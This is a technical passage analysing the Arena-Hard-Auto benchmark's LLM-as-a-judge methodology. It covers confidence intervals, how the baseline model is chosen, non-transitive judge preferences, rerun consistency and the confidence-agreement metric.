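- Drawing from the 1,540 weighted wins and losses, as if each strong verdict were three separate ones, gives about ±2.4 points.
- Drawing whole verdicts, each with its weight, gives about ±3.5 points.
- Drawing whole prompts, with both verdicts together, gives up to ±5.0 points, the extreme case in which the second verdict always repeats the first.

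The last method is the soundest because two verdicts on the same pair of answers are not independent. Yorke resampled whole prompts for her own comparisons.

The published v0.1 intervals look most like the first method. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8, with an interval of (−2.3, 2.7). Drawing whole verdicts would give a margin that small only if more than a third of them were ties and hardly any were strong. So the intervals are probably too narrow, which would also make the benchmark's separability too high. Part of the apparent gain from judging in both orders may have the same cause.

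### Settings of the two versions

LMSYS launched v0.1 on 19 April 2024, and version 2.0 followed about a year later. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection page on Hugging Face was updated on 24 April 2025 and lists a dataset last changed on 1 May. The change log for *arena-hard-viewer*, LMArena's tool for browsing the judgments, has a "v2.0 release" entry from about the same time.

| | v0.1 | v2.0 |
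|---|---|---|
| Released | 19 April 2024 | about late April 2025 |
| Prompts | 500 hard | 500 hard, 250 creative writing |
| Baseline model for hard prompts | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini |
| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 |
| Official configuration | GPT-4-Turbo; leaderboards with and without style control | Gemini 2.5 with style control |
| Verdicts per model | 1,000 | 1,000 on hard prompts, 500 on creative writing |
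| Confidence intervals | 95% | 90% |
| Cost of testing one model | $20 to $25 | depends on the judge |

The developers put the cost of running v0.1 at $25 in the LMSYS launch post and at $20 in the paper by Li and colleagues. At $20, each verdict costs two cents. A full run of v2.0 needs 50% more verdicts, and the price of each depends on the judge chosen.

According to Yorke, the v2.0 documentation treats Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with style control switched on, and suggests GPT-4.1 for people who use OpenAI's interface. The code, however, uses GPT-4.1 by default. Two developers can therefore both report an "Arena-Hard v2.0" score but have used different judges.

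Yorke reports the 90% level in the table for her reproduction of the official scoring, which gave GPT-4.1 mini an interval from 46.3% to 50.3%. A 90% interval is about a sixth narrower than a 95% interval from the same data, so v2.0 would look slightly more precise than v0.1 even if nothing else had changed.

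## What the fixed baseline model does to the ranking

Comparing every model only with the baseline requires far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) count the comparisons needed for 22 models and the 750 prompts of v2.0 ("anchor" is their word for the baseline). Comparing all 231 pairs of models takes 173,250 comparisons. Comparing all 22 models with one baseline takes 16,500, or 15,750 if the baseline is not compared with itself. At v0.1's price of two cents per verdict, judging the answers in both orders would cost roughly $6,900 for all pairs and $630 for one baseline.

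A fixed baseline saves more comparisons as a leaderboard grows. When 100 models are already listed, adding another takes 750 comparisons against the baseline alone, or 75,000 against every listed model.

Using a fixed baseline reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes transitivity, meaning that a judge who prefers A to the baseline and the baseline to B would also prefer A to B. Comparing win rates also requires the sizes of the preferences to be additive, as they are in the Bradley-Terry model.

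### Preferences that form a circle

A judge can break transitivity without being careless. Suppose models A, B and C answer the same prompt, and the judge picks whichever of two answers is ahead on two of these three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on correctness and clarity, B beats model C on correctness and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and clarity. If each therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with the model it beats, the choice of baseline alone decides the ranking. With A as the baseline, C scores 60%, A 50% and B 40%. With B as the baseline the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A.

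In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for circles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, on AlpacaEval, an older benchmark of 805 instructions that compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo. They chose 20 models that also had an arena rating, and used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They ran each comparison four times, twice with the answers in each order, averaged the results into a preference between 0 and 1, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

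As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 8.45% of the instructions when comparing three models of similar strength (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4-0314), and on 3.98% when comparing three models far apart in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, whichever models it judged. These counts include milder breaches, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's rate for the three similar models drops to 2.86%, so full cycles, where C beats A, are uncommon with a strong judge.

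Position bias explains part of the problem. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging the two orders gave 17% to 44% fewer breaches than assigning the order at random, and Arena-Hard-Auto also judges both orders. But its judge reasons before giving a verdict and can call a tie, a combination that may increase breaches. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason first, breaches among the three similar models rose from 68 instructions to 153, and the count was still 144 when the judge could also call a tie. Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts and current judges are different, so these figures may not apply to it.

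When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models beat each other in a circle any longer. But the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It scored 72%, which is about 33 points higher on the arena's scale. The two OpenAI models therefore tie if GPT-4o is the baseline and are 4 percentage points apart if Claude 3 Opus is.

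The team then ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only four of the 20 models held the same place in every ranking, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of the places on average. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a swap between neighbours changes two places, and chance alone would produce some swaps. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, reports that changing its baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 shifted the win rates but left the order largely the same.

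### Why a mid-strength baseline works best

The choice of baseline would matter even if the judge were perfectly consistent. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a baseline's answer helps distinguish two models only if its quality lies between theirs. If both models beat it, or both lose to it, the verdicts are the same and don't show which model is better.

A very strong or very weak baseline separates models less often. If we ignore ties and a share p of models beat the baseline on a given prompt, two models picked at random get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% when half the models beat the baseline, but only 18% when 90% or 10% of them do.

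Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0. They used 22 models from the benchmark's repository that also had an arena rating, and five open-weight judges: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. Following the benchmark's instructions, each judge compared every pair of models on all 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 judgments. This works out to one verdict per judge for each pair of answers, whereas the benchmark collects two, so position bias may have added some noise.

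For each judge, the team fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to all the pairs and used it as the reference. They then made 22 further rankings, each from the comparisons with a single baseline, and measured how well each one reproduced the reference. A selection of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Kendall's correlation with the all-pairs ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order, of 231 | Informative prompts |
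|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 6 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 10 | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.870 | 15 | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 45.5% |

Plotted against the baseline's own rank, the correlations form an inverted U. Models in the middle of the field reproduce the reference best, and those at either end do worst. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline for all five judges. With GPT-OSS-120B the correlation fell to 0.662, or 39 pairs in the wrong order. (The summary table in the same paper puts the lowest value for that judge at 0.766, so the size of this drop is uncertain.)

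The evidence against weak baselines is less consistent. As a baseline, Llama 4 Maverick did badly with DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges but better than average with both GPT-OSS judges. When the team repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval with 11 models, a much weaker baseline, Falcon-40B, gave the worst result, with 11 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order, compared with one for Mixtral 8x22B. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently AlpacaEval's own baseline, was second worst with six.

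The last column of the table shows why o3 does so poorly as a baseline. It gives the percentage of prompts that are informative, averaged over all pairs of models. A prompt is informative for a pair if the two models receive different verdicts against the baseline. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, wins and losses can distinguish models on only a third of them. The informative share reaches 45% because the judge also records whether a loss was slight or strong, which can separate two models that both lost. Even with o3-mini, the most informative baseline, 39% of the comparisons don't help determine which of two models is better.

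Informativeness accounts for about 59% of the variation in how well the baselines performed, so something else matters too. Qwen3-235B has an informative share of 57.6%, almost the same as Gemma's, yet using it as the baseline put 18 pairs in the wrong order when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

Benchmark designers have often picked a very strong or very weak model as the baseline because it looks like a natural reference point. For Arena Bench, the forerunner of Arena-Hard-Auto, LMSYS compared every model with GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301, a weak baseline, on 350 prompts. The choice of o3-mini for the hard prompts of v2.0 looks better, at least for these 22 models. A baseline is mid-strength only relative to the models under test, so one that suits one generation will be too weak for a later one.

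### How many prompts it takes to separate two models

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs before a difference between two models counts as reliable evidence. They used the sign test, which counts how often each model got the better verdict against the baseline, leaving out prompts where the verdicts were equal. If the models are equally good, each should be ahead on about half of the remaining prompts, so the test is like checking whether a coin is fair.

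Suppose the better model is really ahead on a share p of the informative prompts. The standard formula for the number of informative prompts needed is

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. If the better model leads 55% to 45%, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.82, and squaring that and rounding up gives 617.

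Those are 617 informative prompts. If only 61% of the prompts are informative, as with o3-mini, the benchmark needs 617/0.61, or 1,012 in all. With o3's 45% it needs 1,372. The requirement falls quickly for larger leads:

| Lead on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% to 40% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
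| 65% to 35% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% to 30% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to detect a 55% lead the usual 80% of the time with any of the 22 baselines. By the same formula, they would detect it about 69% of the time with o3-mini and 58% with o3. Reaching 80% would take a lead of roughly 56% with o3-mini and 57% with o3. The 500 hard prompts alone would detect a given lead less often, since even with o3-mini only about 305 of them are informative.

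The sign test also ignores how strong each verdict is, although Arena-Hard-Auto uses that information. The team therefore ran simulations with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference. At an average informative share of 54%, detecting a 5-point lead required 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test, which is still more than the benchmark has.

Leads this small are common at the top of the arena's leaderboard, although the share of votes a model wins is not quite the same as the share of verdicts that rate it better than a baseline.

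### Whether the baseline matters as much as the judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline has an effect comparable to that of the choice of judge, and often larger. Kendall's correlation with the arena's human ranking differs by 0.18 between their best and worst judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between their best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. Designers usually give far more thought to the judge than to the baseline.

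This comparison exaggerates the role of the baseline. It covers 22 baselines but only five judges, so the gap between the highest and lowest results would tend to be wider for baselines even if both choices mattered equally. The standard deviation depends less on the number of options. It is between 0.04 and 0.07 across the baselines and about 0.07 across the judges, so the two choices seem to matter about equally. Using o3 as the baseline gave poor rankings with both large and small judges, so a better judge does not make the choice of baseline harmless.

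### The case for keeping one baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues still consider a single baseline usable. They accept that judges break transitivity on individual prompts, but argue that averaging hundreds of verdicts removes most of the resulting noise and leaves a practical approximation of the models' relative quality. Their data give this some support. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average baseline ordered only about 11 of 231 pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking. Xu and colleagues' experiment also supports the argument, since it found no circles among whole models.

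Averaging works when the contradictions on different prompts point in different directions. It can't correct a persistent mismatch, such as the one between GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, or recover information from prompts on which the baseline beats every other model. When the team varied the number of prompts, the average baseline agreed with the human ranking about as well as all-pairs comparison did at around 600 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, agreement was still far lower even with all 750.

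### Other ways to pair the models

The most thorough alternative is to compare every pair of models and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. When Xu and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval, Kendall's correlation with the arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Among 20 models, this means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17. Both figures include a correction for answer length. Without that correction, comparing all pairs reduced the number of misordered pairs from 35 to 30, so correcting for length improved the ranking far more than removing the baseline did.

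Using several baselines is a compromise, but each extra one takes nearly as much work as another full run. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V3, a single baseline drawn at random had an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, and adding more baselines raised it. Extra baselines could add at most 0.08, less than the 0.10 gained by replacing o3 with a random model, which took no extra work.

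Son and colleagues' Arena-Lite runs a knockout tournament for each prompt. It draws a random bracket, the judge compares the answers in each match, and the winner advances. With 22 models, this takes 21 matches per prompt. One tournament identifies only a champion, but drawing a new bracket for every prompt produces enough different pairings to rank all the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Strong models play up to five matches per prompt and weak ones may play only one, so the method collects most data near the top, where models are hardest to tell apart.

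Son and colleagues tested Arena-Lite in simulations based on arena ratings, then with real judges on Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts and 19 leading arena models. In both tests, Arena-Lite matched the arena's ranking more closely than comparison with a baseline did. *ArenaRL* (2026), which uses tournaments to train models rather than rank them, suggests that the bracket format may matter. In its experiments, a seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair (an average win rate of 32.5% versus 32.9%), while two more elaborate formats did worse.

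Dynamic matching uses earlier results to choose each opponent. SWIM, Xu and colleagues' version, first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model from the leaderboard on every prompt. It then estimates the new model's strength, picks the closest opponent not yet used, and repeats the process. Five opponents are enough on a leaderboard of 22 models. SWIM matched the arena almost exactly as well as all-pairs comparison did. A later scheme, *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, also selects pairs adaptively to avoid redundant comparisons.

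For 750 prompts and one verdict per comparison, the costs are:

| Design | Comparisons to rank 22 models | Comparisons to add a 23rd |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 15,750 | 750 |
| Three baselines | 45,000 | 2,250 |
| Arena-Lite | 15,750 | up to 16,500, with new brackets |
| SWIM | 56,250 | 3,750 |
| All pairs | 173,250 | 16,500 |

Arena-Lite needs as few comparisons as a single baseline to rank a batch of models together, but a model added later can't be fitted into the finished brackets. A single baseline still needs by far the fewest comparisons for a public leaderboard that adds models one at a time.

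A developer choosing between two checkpoints doesn't need an outside baseline. Comparing them directly takes 750 comparisons instead of 1,500, and every verdict other than a tie shows which checkpoint the judge preferred. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with a baseline, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside baseline for three models or fewer.

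For a full leaderboard, the paper recommends a mid-strength baseline and a small trial before the main run. In its data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. Trying all 22 candidates on ten prompts takes 2,310 comparisons, about a seventh as many as a full run with one baseline.

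## Whether the judge gives the same verdict twice

A judge can give different verdicts on the same two answers, even with the same instructions. Calculations of how many prompts a benchmark needs treat each verdict as fixed.

Developers try to keep the judge's verdicts consistent by requesting one fixed version of the model (called pinning) and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

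A judge that runs on a hosted model often doesn't give the same verdict twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three likely causes. Providers process many customers' requests together, and rounding errors depend on how many there are. Some models send each token through only part of their network, and the other requests can affect which part. Requests may also reach different hardware. Customers can't observe any of this, so Ayyagari treats the causes as hypotheses. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the judge writes, and everything after it may change.

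### An unchanged rerun

Yorke measured the effect on the 500 hard prompts of v2.0. She used the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, and o3-mini, the baseline, in every run. The judge was a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. For each prompt, she averaged the verdicts from the two answer orders and recorded a win, loss or tie, depending on which side the average favoured. She completed 17 runs on one day in October 2026, three with the benchmark's default instructions and two with each of seven variants.

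The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on her evenly spaced scale. But on average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs, a share called the test-retest disagreement. Most of these prompts moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other.

Her counting rule accounts for a little of the disagreement. If the judge calls a tie in one order and a slight win in the other, the prompt counts as a win, so a small change in one verdict can alter the outcome. Counting such prompts as ties lowers the disagreement to 19.3%.

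Verdicts change most often on close calls. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer. Where that run showed no preference, 43.4% of prompts changed outcome between the other two runs. At the two strongest levels of preference, about 5% did.

The score stays steady because the changes mostly cancel out. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change counts as half a win, as a move between a tie and a win does, GPT-4.1 mini's net gain is 3.5 wins in 497 prompts, or 0.7 percentage points. If all 105 had favoured the same model, the score would have shifted by more than 10 points.

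A shift of one point can change a model's rank when scores are close. Under the benchmark's own scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in the three default runs, because several other models scored within about two points of it.

### Why the rate differs between experiments

Ayyagari found much lower rates of changed verdicts on the v0.1 prompts. Four judges compared ten models' answers with those of GPT-4-0314, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 3.57%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.94% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 5.16%. The true rates may be higher because Ayyagari did not disable caching, so providers could have returned stored replies to repeated requests.

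Yorke's 21.2% is about four times the highest of these figures. One reason is that each of her outcomes depends on two verdicts. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of changing, at least one of the two changes on about 10% of prompts. She also chose two models whose published comparison was near 50%, which makes close verdicts common. The ten models in Ayyagari's test are all far newer than GPT-4-0314 and presumably beat it clearly on many prompts.

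Yorke suggests that the output format may matter most, since disagreement is only 2% to 7% in her own setups that ask for only a label. But Ayyagari's judges also gave reasons before their verdicts, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Yorke's figure is probably the better guide for two closely matched models.

In Ayyagari's experiment, the effect of this noise on the ranking depended on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top three and the top five each contained the same models in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the set of models in the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

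The limited number of prompts still adds more uncertainty than the judge's noise. Ayyagari averaged out Gemini's noise over the ten runs and then resampled the prompts. Six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate, and restoring the noise did not change that number. For the other three judges, restoring the noise added at most one pair. A confidence interval from resampling whole prompts already covers both sources of uncertainty, because the resampled verdicts contain the judge's noise.

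### What different instructions change

The variants in Yorke's experiment come from three choices, which give eight combinations:

- the benchmark's own criteria, or a list that puts accuracy first;
- reasoning before the verdict, or the label alone;
- no description of the task, or a statement that the prompt comes from a coding-assistance task.

Comparing a variant with the default setup mixes the effect of the instructions with changes that would have happened anyway. Yorke therefore subtracts the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups. With the benchmark's own criteria and the label alone, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the default. The default's own disagreement was 21.2% and the variant's was 5.6%, so the excess is

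41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points

To see why the formula works, let p be the chance of a given outcome for one prompt under the first setup and q its chance under the second. The expected excess is then half the sum of (p − q)² over the three outcomes, which is zero only if p = q for every outcome.

A variant can also show excess disagreement just because it is more consistent than the default. If the default splits evenly between a win and a tie on some prompt, and the variant always calls a tie, the two disagree half the time. The default disagrees with itself 50% of the time and the variant 0%, which averages to 25%, so the excess is 25 points. Yorke deliberately counts this as an effect of the instructions. Measured against only the default's disagreement with itself, the excess for the label-only setup is 20.5 points.

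| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Own test-retest disagreement | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

Asking the judge for the label alone raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered the score by 4.09 points, to 49.4. Extra ties can move a score towards 50 but not past it, so the judge also seems to have shifted slightly towards o3-mini. The missing explanation may not be the cause, because this setup also drops the instructions to write an answer first and to correct mistakes.

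The label-only setups are the most repeatable of the eight, probably because a judge that writes only a label has far fewer tokens on which two runs can diverge. This doesn't make their verdicts better, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly repeatable.

Putting accuracy first barely changed the score, although it changed more outcomes than a rerun does. The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly. Its excess on coding prompts was 2.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

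In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers to questions were correct. More detailed instructions reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy much. A shift that large is hardly noise, but the study's smaller differences are harder to interpret because, as Yorke points out, it has no rerun under identical conditions for comparison.

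### A different judge

In May 2026 Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges, keeping the default instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by 0.18 points but gave a different outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes.

She measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Her version penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

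| Pair of judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and itself, rerun | 0.763 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 |

Different judges agree with each other less than GPT-4.1 agrees with itself. But Yorke ran Gemini and Claude only once each, so she could not measure how much each disagrees with itself and subtract that. For Gemini, she could subtract only the disagreement between GPT-4.1's May and August runs, which left 19.0 points of extra disagreement. Those two runs used a model name that wasn't pinned to a fixed version, so the model may have changed between them. The judges also ran with different code and settings, and Gemini's internal reasoning was switched off.

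Gemini's noise may not explain much of the difference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on older benchmarks and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but was strongly biased by position. On MT-Bench, one of the two positions won about 62% of its comparisons, although every pair appeared in both orders. Arena-Hard-Auto largely cancels this bias by judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, but the result shows that a judge's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong.

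In Ayyagari's test, changing the judge affected the ranking more than rerunning the same judge did. Kendall's correlation between rankings from repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.96. Between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.64, which means the two judges ordered about 8 of the 45 model pairs differently. The lower figure is less certain, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the models' answers and the two judges may have treated unfinished answers differently.

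### Whether verdicts follow from the stated criteria

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, from systematic error, which biases them. Rerunning the judge reveals only random error. A judge could give the same verdict every time for reasons that have little to do with its instructions.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this problem on the 500 prompts of v0.1. They told four judges to compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. All six ratings used the five-step scale. The team then fitted the formula

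overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

If the overall verdicts follow from the five ratings, the error should be small. A second version of the formula added squares and products of the ratings, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. The team reported the share of variation in the overall verdicts that even the better version left unexplained:

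| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the criteria they receive, and that the resulting rankings can be largely noise. The figures probably overstate the problem. The instructions required each judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for each prompt, and a formula with the same weights for every prompt would not fit a judge that did so faithfully.

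Unreadable replies add to the unexplained share. When the software could not extract a rating, it recorded no preference. This happened with 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings in the runs without reasoning, but only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

The team also found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria, which suggests that the judges hardly distinguished them. Some of this is expected, because the models in that test ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and any sensible criterion would rank them in much the same order.

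After the conversion to Bradley-Terry scores, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ranking. Feuer and colleagues see this as evidence that the conversion hides uncertainty. But the calculation appears to cover only about a dozen models, each averaged over hundreds of prompts, and averaging removes most random error. With so few models, a formula with five adjustable weights will fit closely in any case. The version that adds squares and products of the criteria has 20 weights, enough to fit any scores for a dozen models perfectly.

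The experiment also used its own instructions, which forbade the judge to write an answer first, and it didn't use any of the benchmark's official judges. Its results are good reason to distrust a small judge's separate scores for correctness or style, but they don't show that Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings are noise.

### Ranking models and labelling answers

The evidence supports using the benchmark to rank models whose scores are far apart. In Ayyagari's reruns, no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it, and each judge's top-ranked model stayed the same. Comparing models with close scores requires using the same judge for both. In Yorke's experiment, a rerun changed the score by up to 1.2 points and a new judge changed it by up to 4, so a three-point gap between scores from different judges is weak evidence that one model is better.

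Single verdicts are much less dependable. Developers sometimes use them as training labels that mark one answer as better than another, or to list the prompts on which a new version of a model does worse than the old one. For two models as close as Yorke's, about a fifth of the outcomes would change if the developer ran the judge again.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that language-model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts in a matched comparison, and far more so than crowd workers.

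Repeating each judgment and combining the results helps, but some questions need many repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured an average change rate of 13.6% at a temperature of 1. For the 28% of questions with the highest rates, reaching 90% fidelity took 15 or more trials. Yorke did not test whether combining runs would have stabilised her outcomes.

Running the judge again also can't establish which verdict is right. On the competitive-programming prompt with three worked examples, GPT-4.1 mini's program fails all three and o3-mini's passes all three. The default setup still gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in May, and the August rerun reversed that verdict.

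## How a benchmark is scored against the arena

The usual check on an automatic benchmark is its rank correlation with the arena. A benchmark can have a high correlation and still be useless for comparing models of similar quality. Suppose 20 models fall into five groups of four, with wide gaps between the groups and narrow gaps inside them, and a benchmark puts the groups in the right order but reverses the order within each one. The squared rank differences in each group add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 100/7,980, or 0.92. A developer who used this benchmark to choose between two models from the same group would always pick the worse one.

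A correlation between ranks also ignores how precise the scores are. MT-Bench separates only 22.6% of model pairs, yet its Spearman correlation with the arena is 91.3% according to LMSYS and 89.9% according to a later version of the paper by Li and colleagues. It also ignores the uncertainty in the arena's own ranks. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow.

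Li and colleagues therefore proposed three further metrics: separability, confidence agreement and the pair rank Brier score. They recommend using all three together because none is sufficient alone.

### Separability and confidence agreement

Separability is a simple count. For n models,

separability = (pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap) / (n(n − 1)/2)

With 20 models, the denominator is 190 model pairs. The formula doesn't use arena data, so it measures how well a benchmark separates models, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

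Confidence agreement brings in the arena. Each pair of models receives one of three scores:

- +1 if the benchmark and the arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order;
- −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders;
- 0 if either one fails to separate them.

The final figure is the average of these scores:

confidence agreement = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / (pairs counted)

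Take four models with these invented intervals:

| Model | Arena | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1290 to 1310 | 67 to 73 |
| B | 1245 to 1265 | 57 to 63 |
| C | 1235 to 1255 | 47 to 53 |
| D | 1190 to 1210 | 54 to 60 |

Four models make six pairs:

| Pair | Arena | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead | A ahead | +1 |
| A and C | A ahead | A ahead | +1 |
| A and D | A ahead | A ahead | +1 |
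| B and C | not separated | B ahead | 0 |
| B and D | B ahead | not separated | 0 |
| C and D | C ahead | D ahead | −1 |

The arena separates five of the six pairs, and the benchmark also separates four of those five. They order three of those four the same way and one the opposite way, so the scores add up to 2. Dividing by all six pairs gives a confidence agreement of 0.33, and dividing by the five pairs the arena separates gives 0.40. Spearman's correlation for the same two rankings is 0.80, because only C and D trade places.

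### Which pairs count

The paper by Li and colleagues averages the scores over all unique pairs of models. Under that definition, confidence agreement can never exceed separability, because a pair the benchmark doesn't separate adds nothing to the total. But the figures that Li and colleagues report for 20 models break this rule:

| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% |
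| Arena-Hard-Auto | 87.4% | 90.9% |

Arena-Hard-Auto's 90.9% is even higher than the arena's own separability of 85.8%, which should be a second upper limit.

The April 2024 launch post suggests an explanation. In it, LMSYS defines agreement only for pairs that the reference, here the arena, "can separate with confidence". The first version of the paper changed the definition to all unique pairs but repeated the post's percentages (26.1% for MT-Bench, 81.2% for AlpacaEval and 89.1% for Arena-Hard-Auto), so the calculation evidently did not change.

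Arithmetic supports this. Each percentage must be a whole number divided by the number of pairs counted. With 190 pairs, 50 gives 26.3% and 51 gives 26.8%, so no whole number gives 26.6%. A denominator of either 154 or 143 reproduces all three percentages in the later table. With 154, the fractions are 41/154 for MT-Bench and 140/154 for Arena-Hard-Auto. The post's figures fit 165 or 138.

None of these matches the 163 pairs implied by the arena's separability. Rerunning the bootstrap shifts the ends of the intervals, which could explain a difference of two pairs, but a difference of nine suggests that the later table was based on different votes or intervals. LMArena's README points to the paper for the definition of confidence agreement and to a separate notebook for the code. The smaller denominator is therefore inferred from the post's definition and arithmetic, and has not been confirmed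 in the code.

If the denominator was 154, averaging over all 190 pairs would lower Arena-Hard-Auto's confidence agreement from 90.9% to 73.7% and MT-Bench's from 26.6% to 21.6%. The benchmarks would stay in the same order, since they all share a denominator. But a reader comparing figures from two papers could mistake a difference in denominators for a difference in benchmark quality.

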